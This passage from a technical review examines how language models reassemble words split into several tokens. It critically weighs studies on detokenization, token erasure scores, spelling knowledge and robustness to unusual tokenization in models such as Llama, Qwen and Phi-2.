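$$e_v \cdot h_L = e_v \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell \le L} e_v \cdot a_\ell + \sum_{\ell \le L} e_v \cdot m_\ell$$

An output that the lens decodes as "eating" usually adds a lot to the score for "eating", so removing it lowers the score directly, however the layer produced it. Removing a random output doesn't control for this, because a random output adds much less to the score. Kaplan and colleagues ran a fairer test in a separate experiment, which measured the effect without the lens. Removing such outputs also made the model worse at naming the capitals of countries.

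The size of the fall still shows that, in most cases, the rest of the network doesn't contribute enough to make the word readable without those one or two outputs. The contribution needed is therefore concentrated in a few layers, which could have either retrieved or calculated it.

### The evidence for composition

Busigin and Pinter argue that the feed-forward layer composes the word from its parts. Their evidence comes partly from the pairs that share a first fragment, such as the successful fo|lder and the failed fo|od. In these pairs, copying layer 1's feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap in canonicity, while copying the same layer's attention output closed only 1%.

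Copying the output also changed the model's predictions. The intervention raised the share of cases where the most likely next token was the same as after the intact form of the successful word from 1.9% to 26.8%. The successful split had a match rate of 64.0%, so the intervention closed 40% of the gap. Copying an output from an unrelated word closed 2%.

The copied vector might contain only the last fragment, "lder", and not the combination "folder". This is less likely because copying layer 0's output, which also depends on the last fragment, didn't have a comparable effect. A stricter control would copy layer 1's output from ho|lder into fo|od. If the result moved towards "folder" nearly as much as before, the vector would mainly carry the last fragment.

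Busigin and Pinter then multiplied layer 1's feed-forward output in successfully reconstructed words by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4, where 0 removes the output and 1 leaves it unchanged. When they scaled the output at the last fragment, average canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. Scaling it at the first fragment made almost no difference.

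They found no threshold or sudden step in the curve and concluded that this rules out retrieval from a discrete key-value memory. They think the layer instead applies a continuous transformation to the last fragment and the signal from attention.

### Does the smooth curve rule out a lookup?

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the scaling takes place after any lookup would already have happened. In the key-value formula, the scaled output is

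$$\alpha \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The factor $\alpha$ doesn't change $x$, the keys or the activations. Even if the layer had retrieved a single stored vector, all or nothing, varying $\alpha$ would change how much of that vector is added, and the result would still change smoothly.

A small example gives a similar curve. Suppose the hidden state is (5, 0) without the layer's output, the layer retrieves the stored vector (0, 4), and the intact word has the state (5, 4). The cosine similarity between (5, 4α) and (5, 4) is then:

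| Factor α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intact word | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The similarity rises smoothly to a peak at 1 and then falls, even though the lookup was discrete. The example leaves out the later layers, which could turn a gradual change into a step, but there is no general reason to expect a lookup to make them do so.

Averaging could also hide sharp thresholds in individual words. Suppose each word's canonicity jumped from 0.78 to 0.95 at its own value of $\alpha$, and these thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average would then rise in a straight line. Plotting a curve for each word would show whether this happens.

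The argument also applies only to a memory whose output changes abruptly when its input changes slightly, and few people propose that kind of memory. The activations in Geva and colleagues' formula vary continuously, and most outputs combine many values. Kaplan and colleagues call the inner lexicon "soft" because the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. In memories like these, a small change in the input would usually cause a small change in the output.

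The value at $\alpha = 0$ is still 0.78, well above the average of 0.65 for the worst fifth of all splits, so the rest of the network partly reconstructs these words without layer 1's feed-forward output. Removing layer 0's output did about as much damage. Whether the word is looked up or computed, the process therefore does not happen entirely in one layer.

Removing any single feed-forward output after layer 3 left average canonicity above 0.93. This seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' result, since they could read the word in feed-forward outputs only from around layers 3 and 4 onward. But Kaplan and colleagues chose different layers for each word, while Busigin and Pinter removed the same layer's output for every word. If removing one layer's output lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.60 for only 5% of the words, the average would fall by less than 0.02. The later outputs may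 also make the word readable to the lens without being needed for the state at layer 30.

### What each account has to explain

Artificial splits are better evidence against a simple lookup than the scaling experiment. The model is unlikely to have stored "folder" under the unfamiliar pair "fo" and "lder", yet it reconstructs the word well. The same applies to many words with typos. If there is a lookup, its keys must match new spellings, so the model has to compute something that different spellings have in common.

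A general rule can't explain every case either. Nothing in "fo" and "lder" indicates something that holds papers, so the model must have learned to connect this combination with the meaning of "folder". The embedding table contains a vector for the whole word, but a model that receives fo|lder never uses that row as input, so the connection must be in other weights. By contrast, the model could work out much of the meaning of a word such as "unhelpful" from its parts.

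Rare words and names are also harder to recover than common ones. This is consistent with the feed-forward layers storing individual words and names, but a general rule that training had tuned to common combinations of fragments might produce the same pattern.

A combination of computation and lookup would explain most of these results. The early layers would convert the fragments into a distinctive code for the combination, and later layers would use that code to retrieve what the model had learned about the word.

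### Experiments that could separate the accounts

A team at Google DeepMind tested a similar mixed account on athletes' names. They extracted five feed-forward layers from a Pythia model. On a filtered set of names, these layers identified the athlete's sport from a first name and surname with 86% accuracy. The team asked whether single neurons recognized a whole name and directly supplied everything the model had learned about the person.

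To measure whether a neuron responds to a combination, they used a quantity called non-linear excess. If $A$ means that the first name is "Michael" and $B$ that the surname is "Jordan", and $E$ is the average activation, it is

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

A neuron whose activation is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for everything else scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that adds 0.5 for each matching name scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

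Some neurons detected the combination themselves and passed the result directly to the attention head that reads out the sport, but they accounted for a median of only about 23% of the total effect. Interrupting the connections between the five layers also reduced performance. The team concluded that the layers work in several steps, which rules out the simplest version of a lookup by single neurons.

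They then considered whether the first steps only give each name a distinctive code, with the lookup coming later. Steps that did only this should work the same way on known and unknown names, but the feed-forward layers produced larger outputs for known names, even in layer 1. The team therefore rejected the strict version of this idea but found some support for a looser one. They wrote that they had mostly failed to work out the full computation. Matching names to sports is a different task from recovering a word, so the result only suggests what might happen with fragments.

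The same method could test the two accounts of detokenization. An experimenter could swap the endings of gar|den and pil|low to make "garlow" and "pilden", which look like English words but have no stored meaning. If particular neurons responded to the combination in "garden" but none responded similarly to "garlow", this would support the stored-entry account. Similar responses to both would support the general-rule account. The experiment should also include real multi-token words, because the model has had the chance to store their exact fragments.

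To test this causally, an experimenter could disable the neurons with the highest non-linear excess for "garden" and check whether the model still reconstructs gar|lic and hid|den. If the model failed only on "garden", those neurons would hold something specific to that word. If it also failed on other words that share a fragment with "garden", the neurons would more likely be part of a general process for combining fragments.

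## What becomes of the fragments once the word is formed?

In Llama 2-7B, the fragments of a word become hard to read from the hidden state of its last token in the same early layers where the whole word becomes readable. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and interpret it as evidence of a process that forms words. Despite the name, the model can still write out the fragments when it receives only that kind of state, so the state must still contain enough information to recover them.

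### What the probes found

Feucht and colleagues first tested their linear probes on names from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept the 5,063 statements that Llama 2-7B completes correctly, so the model had presumably learned something about each name. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes for the current token ("Wars") and the previous one ("Star") became much less accurate over the early layers. Accuracy showed no comparable drop at tokens outside the names or at the first token of a name.

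The same thing happened at the ends of 80,606 multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles and at the ends of names in those articles. Llama 3-8B showed a similar pattern for both.

At single-token names, the probe could identify the previous token nearly 100% of the time. Erasure therefore happens at a name when the previous token belongs to the same name, rather than at every name.

On ordinary text, the probes gradually become worse at identifying the current and previous tokens and better at predicting the next one. There is also a mild decline at the first and middle tokens of names. The drop is earlier and steeper at the last token of a word or name.

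The result for names is cleaner than the result for words. The Wikipedia sample had about 256,000 tokens, and 80,606 multi-token words would take up at least 161,000 of them. English text contains far fewer split words than that, so many of the cases are probably whole words with a comma or full stop attached, which count as multi-token words if the text is split at spaces. The last token of "together," is the comma, so a drop there is weak evidence of how a model assembles fragments. Repeating the test without punctuation would show how much this matters.

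A model can erase information even though each layer only adds to the residual stream. The embedding of "Wars" remains part of the sum at that position, but a later layer can cancel it by adding a vector that points the opposite way, or can add so much in the same directions that the probe picks another token. Each layer has its own probe, which can learn to ignore unrelated additions. But the probes were trained on a general sample of text, in which most positions are not the end of a name, so they had little chance to learn to ignore anything a layer adds only at the ends of names.

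### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. They measure how far the probability that a probe gives to the correct token drops between layer 1 and layer 9 (counting from zero). At every position in the sequence, they do this for the two tokens before it, and at the last position also for the token itself. If $D_{\text{in}}$ is the sum of the drops for tokens inside the sequence and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the sum for tokens before it, a sequence of $n$ tokens has the score

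$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n + 1}$$

The division makes sequences of different lengths comparable, since the two sums have $2n + 1$ terms between them.

Suppose a text contains "the sudden twists", and the tokenizer splits "twists" into tw and ists. With invented drops, the five terms for "twists" are:

| Hidden state at | Token the probe should identify | Position of that token | Drop |
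|---|---|---|---|
| ists | ists | inside | 0.8 |
| ists | tw | inside | 0.9 |
| ists | sudden | outside | 0.1 |
| tw | sudden | outside | 0.1 |
| tw | the | outside | 0 |

The score is (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0) / 5 = 0.30.

The subtraction is meant to find the right boundaries. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into Cal, g and ary. Scoring only g and ary leaves Cal outside the sequence, so any drop for Cal is subtracted from the score. The full word should score higher.

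The score also goes up when the probability for a token outside the sequence rises between the two layers, because the drop is then negative. A sequence of $n$ tokens (two or more) has $2n-2$ terms inside and three outside, so drops inside can contribute at most $(2n-2)/(2n+1)$, or 0.40 for two tokens and 0.57 for three. Yet "storm", as a sequence of two tokens, scored 0.716 on text from the Pile. If the researchers applied the formula as published, nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences in that list exceed the limit for their length, and part of their score must come from the probes getting better at identifying the text before the sequence, which is not erasure.

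The other side effect favours long sequences. If every probability drops by the same amount $d$ and no words form, the score is $d(2n-5)/(2n+1)$, which is −0.20$d$ for two tokens, 0.14$d$ for three and 0.71$d$ for ten. Since ordinary tokens lose some information over these layers, a long phrase can get a fairly high score without being a unit.

### From scores to an inner lexicon

To divide a document, Feucht and colleagues score every sequence of tokens in it, whatever its length. A 100-token document has 5,050 such sequences. They accept the highest-scoring sequence, then the next highest that doesn't overlap with any already accepted, and continue until the accepted sequences cover the whole text. Many of these are single tokens.

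In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences were "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555), followed by "low bass" and "flat ninths,". Near the bottom was ", and fast whole" (0.016), which is not a unit. To list the inner lexicon, the researchers divided 500 documents this way, kept the sequences of two or more tokens that occurred more than once, and averaged each sequence's scores.

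They compared the list with the multi-token words and names in the same documents. Precision is the share of the list's entries that are among these words and names, and recall is the share of these words and names that appear in the list.

| Model | Text | Sequences found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Wikipedia | 1,808 | 44.9% |
| Llama 2-7B | Pile | 1,658 | 29.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | Wikipedia | 892 | about 5% |
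| Llama 3-8B | Pile | not stated | about 3% |

The 44.9% consists of 30.6% words and 14.3% names. Recall was only 1.6% for each. These figures imply that the method found about 550 of some 35,000 different multi-token words. Recall was low partly because the method required a sequence to occur twice, and many split words are rare enough to occur only once in 500 articles. Using layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9 reduced recall to 0.2 or 0.3% but hardly changed precision. Such an isolated peak would be unexpected if the process in the model were gradual.

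Precision is hard to judge too, because nobody has a correct list of what the model treats as units. "North Dakota" counts as a success, and "began operations" counts as an error even if the model treats it as a unit. One control would be to compare ratings of the extracted phrases with ratings of random phrases of the same length and frequency.

A later method, *ToMMeR* (2025), finds names without relying on erasure. It trains a small detector to decide whether a span of text is a name. The detector computes how well the hidden states of the tokens match each other, in a way modelled on attention, and combines these matches with values from the span's last token and the token after it. Such a detector can only learn the kind of unit it was trained to find, whereas the erasure score might reveal units that nobody had thought to label.

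### Why did the method do so badly on Llama 3?

Feucht and colleagues attribute the low precision to Llama 3's larger tokenizer vocabulary. More words are single tokens, so the inner lexicon may consist mostly of longer expressions. The list for Llama 3 includes "gold medalists", "may refer to:", "thank you for your understanding" and LaTeX typesetting commands. None of these counts as a word or name, so the 5% understates how many plausible units the method found.

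But the list also includes "an unincorpor", "order of the NK" and "ate women's football", which begin or end in the middle of a word. In one short biography of a swimmer, the highest-scoring sequence was the period ending one sentence and the start of the next, ". After the Games she commented", followed by an opening quotation mark. A larger vocabulary doesn't explain why a lexicon would contain such pieces.

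Llama 3 also still has to assemble many words from fragments. Erasure occurred at the ends of its multi-token words, and Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to recover more multi-token words from Llama 3 than from Llama 2. If these words are in the inner lexicon, a good method should find them, but the erasure score misses most of them. The score's preference for long sequences could produce this result if erasure at word endings stands out less from the general decline in Llama 3. Vocabulary size may explain some of the longer phrases, but the evidence better fits the explanation that the score doesn't transfer well between the two models. Subtracting the average drop at ordinary tokens from each term of the score would be easy to try and would remove some of the bias.

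Feucht and colleagues measured erasure only in English and in these two Llama models. For CounterFact, they included only names the model could answer questions about. They suggest testing invented towns and people who are not famous. If the erasure score rose with how often a name appears in the training data, it might indicate how familiar the model is with that name. Busigin and Pinter cite erasure as complementary evidence for detokenization, but their patching experiments on twelve models measure how well a word forms, not whether its fragments fade. Later work mostly addresses where the fragments go.

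### Can the model spell the word from its identity?

Using Patchscopes, Kaplan and colleagues recovered all the fragments in the right order for most multi-token words. This worked best with states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2-7B, where the linear probes already recover the fragments less reliably.

The simplest explanation is that the state identifies the word and the model then spells it. Suppose a state represents "northeastern" but contains no information about the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model can still produce those four tokens because it learned from its training text that the word is written that way. It does the same whenever it writes the word.

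Morand and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. In their experiment, Phi-2 could write out most names from one hidden state, but few random token sequences. Linear probes, however, identify preceding tokens better at ordinary positions than at the end of a name. If Phi-2 were simply reading stored fragments from the vector, it should, like the probes, have done better with ordinary sequences. The probes and the trained prompt were tested on different models, but the contrast is large.

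The evidence from mistakes is more mixed. In a random sample of Phi-2's failures, the model wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which is another name for the same city, and "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini", another Italian name. It probably produced these from what the state represents about the place or person. But it also wrote "GLIS" for "IGLS" and "Hlad" for "Lahd", which have the right letters in the wrong order, as if some record of the spelling had survived without a clear identity. Regeneration from identity probably accounts for most of the successes with familiar names, but for unfamiliar ones the state seems to retain at least traces of the fragments.

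### What models know about the spelling of their tokens

Regeneration requires the model to know how words are spelled. The problem is stricter for single tokens, because the model receives only an entry number for "orange" and never the six letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters on tokens of five or more lowercase letters. Each model saw three examples, then had to write a new token letter by letter. Llama 3-8B spelled 94.41% of 19,724 tokens correctly. Amber-6.7B, which has the smallest vocabulary of the four, spelled 58.86% correctly. Hiraoka and Inui excluded smaller models, of around 3 billion parameters, because they did too badly in early trials.

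Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict each letter from the token's embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes predicted the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. The models spelled the later letters much more accurately than the probes predicted them. When the researchers applied the probes to the hidden states during spelling, accuracy rose suddenly partway through the network, at about 45% of the depth in Llama 3-8B. They conclude that the later layers rebuild the spelling.

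That comparison favours the later layers. To predict the third letter of "token", the probe on the hidden states uses a state from a prompt that already contains "t o", and a model can often guess a letter from the ones before it. The probe on the embedding doesn't get those earlier letters. Even so, the result shows that a model can write out a spelling that nobody can read in full from the embedding it started with. The same could be true of a word's fragments under Patchscopes.

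Writing a word's fragments should be easier than writing a token's letters, because training gives the model more direct practice at it. Every occurrence of "northeastern" in the training text shows that ort follows n. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on altered text to study how models learn a token's letters. They then tested whether a probe could tell from a token's embedding if the token contains a given letter. Guessing would be right half the time.

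On normal web text, the probe was right 66.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced each token's spelling with a fixed random string, accuracy fell to 53.8%. This left grammar and meaning intact, but related words such as "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike. The models therefore learn part of their spelling from the fact that words with similar meanings often share letters.

Some of a model's knowledge of the letters in its tokens comes from the tokenizer. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, leaving no real words in the text, the probe still reached 58.2%. With whole words as tokens, it fell to exactly 50%. The difference arises because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order. If it merges b with c before c with d, it splits "abcd" with a space in front into a and bcd, and if the order is reversed, it produces ab and cd. Which tokens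 can be adjacent therefore depends on their letters, so a model that learns to predict adjacent tokens also learns something about those letters.

The same study corrects earlier measurements for token length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do well just by detecting length. Controlling for length lowered accuracy for GPT-J from 88.0% to 84.0%. With the small model's embeddings, accuracy was also lower for long tokens (62.3% for seven or more letters) than for very short ones (80.4%).

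These results make regeneration plausible, but they don't prove that it happens for any particular word. Developers can also supply the letters directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces each token's embedding with the average of two vectors, the usual learned one and one built from up to 16 bytes of the token's spelling. It is unknown whether erasure would still occur in such a model, but this would be worth testing because the spelling would be present from the first layer.

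### Could the fragments be in directions the probes miss?

A linear probe can fail to detect information that is still there. Hiraoka and Inui used a three-layer probe because a linear one could not extract letters from the embeddings. At the end of a word, the model might convert the fragments into a different format, which a probe trained mostly on other positions would fail to decode.

If a state identifies the word "northeastern", and the tokenizer always splits that word the same way, then the state determines the fragments. A large enough probe with enough examples could learn each word's spelling and produce the fragments from that, which is the same job the layers of the model do in Patchscopes. A more powerful probe therefore can't show whether the state itself holds the fragments unless it is tested on words that were absent from its training. A probe trained only on the ends of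 multi-token words should work on new ones if the state holds the fragments in a general format, and should fail if the state holds only the word's identity.

There is some evidence that a single hidden state can contain a word's meaning and its surface form in different directions. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) takes hidden states from the ends of words and multiplies them by one of two matrices, one built from attention heads that copy meanings and the other from heads that copy tokens. It then tests analogies by adding and subtracting the resulting vectors, as in Paris − France + Japan = Tokyo. The meaning matrix worked better for capital cities, and the token matrix worked better for changes of form such as "quick" to "quickly". Raw hidden states gave much less accurate results. This is only indirect evidence about erased fragments, because changing "quick"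 to "quickly" doesn't require a record of how the tokenizer split the word.

Morand and colleagues could take almost any name of reasonable length and optimize a vector, starting from random noise, until the model wrote out that name. A state therefore has room for several fragments, but models don't usually seem to use it that way.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts lead to different sequences of hidden states, and found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those states. The proof means that "erased" cannot refer to a complete loss of information. But two states can differ so little that no later layer responds to the difference, so a fragment could be recoverable in principle and still be useless to the model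 in practice.

### Does the model keep the fragments at earlier positions?

The hidden states at n, ort and he remain after the word is complete. Later tokens can't change them, and the probes lose much less information at the first and middle tokens of a name than at its last. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on this to reconstruct a text from the last-layer states of all positions together, one per token.

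This explains why a model doesn't need to keep the fragments in the hidden state at the end of a word, because attention can still retrieve them from the earlier states. It probably did so when Morand and colleagues gave Phi-2 the original text along with the hidden state. This can't explain the Patchscopes results, because the second prompt contains none of those earlier states.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled attention heads that copy one token at a time from earlier in the text. Llama 2-7B could no longer copy random tokens, but it still copied English words. When repeating a whole sentence, it began to paraphrase, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Llama 3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. A model seems to rely heavily on the earlier positions to reproduce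 a passage's exact wording, but it can reproduce a familiar word without them.

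## Does the model depend on the recovered word?

Models seem to depend on the recovered word, at least for answering questions. When researchers interfere with the early layers where a word forms, models get more answers wrong, whether a single word is split into two pieces or a whole question is split into characters. It is less clear that models depend on the particular representation that a lens can read, because the models with the most readable words aren't always the best at handling unfamiliar tokenization.

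### Removing the name of a country

Kaplan and colleagues tested this with capital cities. They took country names that have their own token in Llama 2-7B, split each into two fragments, and had the model complete the sentence "The capital of [country] is". They then zeroed the feed-forward outputs in which the input-embedding lens found the country's name, as they had done with words such as eat|ing. These outputs again came from only one or two of the 32 layers.

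| Country name | Feed-forward outputs removed | Correct capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | none | 95% |
| Split | none | 88% |
| Split | random ones | 74% |
| Split | those that carry the name | 41% |

Unlike the experiment on eat|ing, this one measures the damage without the lens, by whether the model names the right city.

Removing random outputs lowers the score by 14 points, which the researchers attribute to damage to the model's recall of facts. The fair comparison is therefore between 74% and 41%. Only countries with single-token names were included, so the percentages are probably based on well under 200 names. Even with 50 names, a 33-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the 7-point drop from splitting the names would be only three or four countries.

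The random control doesn't show whether the model fails because it lost the country's name or because it lost facts about the country. A feed-forward output that contains "France" may also contain facts about France, such as its capital, and zeroing the output removes both. One could check this by zeroing the outputs of the same layers when the country's name is a single token. The model doesn't need to assemble the name in that case, so a similar fall in accuracy would mean that the outputs matter mainly for recalling facts. If accuracy stayed near 95%, the outputs would matter mainly for assembling the name.

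The 41% means that the model still gets nearly half of the capitals it got right with split names when the outputs that most clearly carry the name are removed. Some of the name may remain in other outputs, or the model may get enough information from the separate fragments to find the answer.

### How well do models cope with unfamiliar tokenization?

If models depend on recovered words, they should have trouble when the words are harder to recover. Zheng and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned to follow instructions on 20 English benchmarks, changing only the tokenization of the input. One version split the canonical tokens at random, and another split the whole text into single characters.

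*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* ran similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Languages | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
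| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Qwen2.5 had almost never received text as single characters during training. Yet when it was given GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in this form, its score fell only from 87.3% to 78.8%.

The averages somewhat overstate how much performance the models keep, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when its input was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but guessing alone would give an accuracy of about 25%. Counting only the accuracy above guessing, it kept 19%.

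Both studies tested Llama 3.1-8B, and its relative loss with single-character tokenization was about twice as large across the 27 languages as in English. They used different tasks, so language may not account for the whole difference. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* found that models are more sensitive to non-canonical tokenization in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces. The study excluded nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, from its main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters.

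A similar pattern appears within English. For each question in a version of the ARC test, the researchers predicted whether the model would answer correctly with unfamiliar tokenization. They based the prediction on whether the model answered correctly with canonical tokenization and on how many canonical tokens the question had per word. Tokens per word had a coefficient of −1.11. If this rate was not transformed before the calculation, an extra 0.2 tokens per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{-0.222}$, or about 0.8. Questions with more tokens per word tend to contain rarer words, which are harder to recover, so this result is consistent with dependence on recovery. Such questions may also be harder for other reasons, although the calculation accounts for whether the model could answer them with canonical tokenization.

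Average performance also generally fell as Zheng and colleagues split the text into more tokens. We would expect this if the model has to assemble words from their tokens and needs more layers when there are more of them. But finer splits also make the input less like the training data, which could lower performance even if word recovery were unaffected.

### Recovery from single characters

To look for whole words inside the model, Yang and colleagues split questions from four sets into single characters and gave them to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then calculated the word recovery score, which is the share of canonical tokens that the lens finds. At the best layer, the score ranged from 51.1% to 96.8% across the models and question sets. The score rose early and then levelled off in Gemma, while it rose in two stages in Llama.

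The models can therefore rebuild many canonical tokens from characters. To test whether the models' answers depend on these tokens, Yang and colleagues subtracted the tokens' directions from the hidden states. Accuracy fell when they did this in early layers but not in late ones.

This timing makes sense if the model uses the word early. Once the middle layers have used "France" to find "Paris", the direction for "France" may no longer matter. But almost any disturbance might do more harm in early layers, because it has more layers left to spread through. A late subtraction may also be harmless only because the model has a second copy of the word in another direction.

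### What does the subtraction remove?

The intervention works as follows. If $h$ is a hidden state and $u$ is the vector for a word in the model's output matrix, the new state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

This removes everything that points along $u$ only if $u$ has a length of 1. In general, the part of $h$ along $u$ is multiplied by $1 - \lVert u \rVert^2$. Take $h$ = (3, 4) and a word that points along the first axis:

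| Word vector u | Length | New state h′ | Effect on the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (2.25, 4) | a quarter removed |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 4) | completely removed |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (−9, 4) | reversed and three times as large |

A short vector leaves most of the word in place. A long one adds a strong signal in the opposite direction, and the model might fail because of that signal rather than because it lacks the word. Dividing $u$ by its length first would avoid both problems. The code may do this even though the formula doesn't, but in April 2026 ScienceToStartup, a site that tracks research papers, listed no public code for the paper by Yang and colleagues.

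A second difficulty is that the lens detects words with the input embeddings, while the subtraction uses the output embeddings. In Gemma 2 the two are the same, so the subtraction targets the direction in which the lens found the word. In a model with separate matrices, the output vector for "gas" is the direction that makes "gas" likely as the next token. Subtracting it may remove part of a prediction and leave the recovered word readable. Calculating the recovery score again after the subtraction could test this. If the score hardly changed, the loss of accuracy would need another explanation.

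The experiment also needs a control with unrelated words, to test whether it matters which direction is removed. Subtracting the hidden state's components along the vectors of words absent from the text would be too mild, because those components are usually smaller, so removing them would change the state less. A fairer control would subtract the same amount as the original experiment did, but along an unrelated word's direction. If accuracy then fell much less than before, the model would depend on something specific to the words in the question.

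Transplanting a word would avoid some of these problems. Busigin and Pinter did this with activation patching, and the hidden state near the end of the network became more similar to that of the transplanted word. In a question about the capital of France, spelled out in characters, one could replace the hidden state at the last letter of "France" in an early layer with the one from the last letter of "Germany". If the answer changed from Paris to Berlin, the copied state would have determined which country the model used. General damage could stop the model from answering Paris, but it would be unlikely to make the model answer Berlin.

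### Blocking attention within a word

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent words from forming. Before the model turned attention scores into weights, they set every score between characters of the same canonical token, such as the six characters of "France", to minus infinity. The corresponding weights became zero, so these characters could no longer exchange information directly. The researchers left attention between characters of different tokens in place.

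Blocking this attention in only the first five layers lowered the recovery score for all three models on all four question sets. This fits the findings on words made of a few fragments, where most of the transfer between fragments also happens in early layers.

Blocking attention in every layer from a chosen one to the last reduced accuracy sharply when the chosen layer was early, and much less when it was later. But starting earlier also blocks more layers. In a 30-layer model, starting at the first layer blocks all 30, while starting at the twenty-first blocks only ten. Blocking five layers at a time and moving that window through the network would separate the effect of which layers are blocked from the effect of how many.

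Blocking attention might also damage the model in general. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving the model the question "What is the capital of France?" as single characters and blocking attention only among the letters of "France". The table shows some of the most likely next tokens.

| Next token | Normal run | Letters of "France" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 99.98% | 18.1% |
| Rome | under 0.01% | 16.9% |
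| Berlin | under 0.01% | 11.7% |
| Madrid | under 0.01% | 6.6% |
| Toronto | under 0.01% | 4.7% |
| London | under 0.01% | 2.9% |

The model still responds to a question about a capital, but it has lost most of the information about which country. Toronto isn't a capital, and neither is Frankfurt, which got 3.8%. This result is the clearest sign that the intervention affects a particular word, but it is a single example, and "Paris" remains the most likely answer. The question mark after "France" can still attend to all six letters, so the model may assemble part of the name there.

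As published, the formula covers every pair of characters in a token, including each character paired with itself, so it also stops a character from attending to its own position. The remaining weights must still add up to 1, so the heads copy more from other words than they normally would, and this extra material could cause some of the damage. A good control would block the same number of links at the same distances, but between characters of different words.

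Blocking attention also supports a more general claim than the subtraction does. It prevents the letters from combining in almost any form, so it shows that the model needs to combine them, but not that the result has to be the single vector that the lens decodes as "France".

### Does recovery explain robustness?

Yang and colleagues present word recovery as the main mechanism that lets models handle text in single characters. On ARC-Easy, however, one of their models recovers more words than another but loses more accuracy. If word recovery were the main mechanism, that model might be expected to lose less.

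| Model | Recovery score at the best layer | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 35.8 points |

Qwen's loss was also small in a separate experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who tested the same model on ARC-Easy and measured a loss of 3.6 points.

Qwen's score also depends strongly on token length. It recovers 86% of two-character canonical tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. The short ones include words such as "of" and "is", which appear in almost every question and are little help in finding the answer. Words such as "planet" or "energy" matter more in a science question. Qwen still answers nearly as many questions as usual, even though the lens misses most of the long tokens.

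The lens may miss many words that Qwen has assembled, because Qwen may represent them along directions other than their input embeddings. Patchscopes could test this. If Qwen could repeat "planet" from the state at the word's last letter, the recovery score would be too low. If it couldn't, Qwen probably answers the questions without forming each long word at one position. It might spread the information over several letters, or use partial clues and the rest of the sentence.

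Recovering words doesn't guarantee a right answer. Llama rebuilds about 70% of the tokens but still loses more than a third of the available points. The missing 30% may include the words that matter most. Llama's score also rises in two stages, so it might recover words too late in the network for knowledge about them to properly affect the answer. The best score over all layers doesn't measure when a word became available.

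Yang and colleagues therefore put more weight on early recovery, and compare models of different sizes within a family. In the Gemma family, the larger model recovers words more strongly in the early layers and is more robust. In the Qwen family, recovery rises consistently with size, even though only some of the models use the same matrix for input and output.

Comparing models from one family removes many differences in design and training. But larger models are also better at most other things, so size could improve recovery and robustness separately. Zheng and colleagues found that the models with the highest normal accuracy also kept the largest share of it when the tokenization changed. A general advantage of stronger models would also explain this result.

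Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families can have similar recovery curves but differ considerably in robustness, so early recovery doesn't show that a model depends on the recovered word here either. They examined whether the input and output share a matrix and whether the model uses sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a position can attend, but neither explained the differences. Mistral-7B uses sliding-window attention, but its recovery resembles that of other models of its size.

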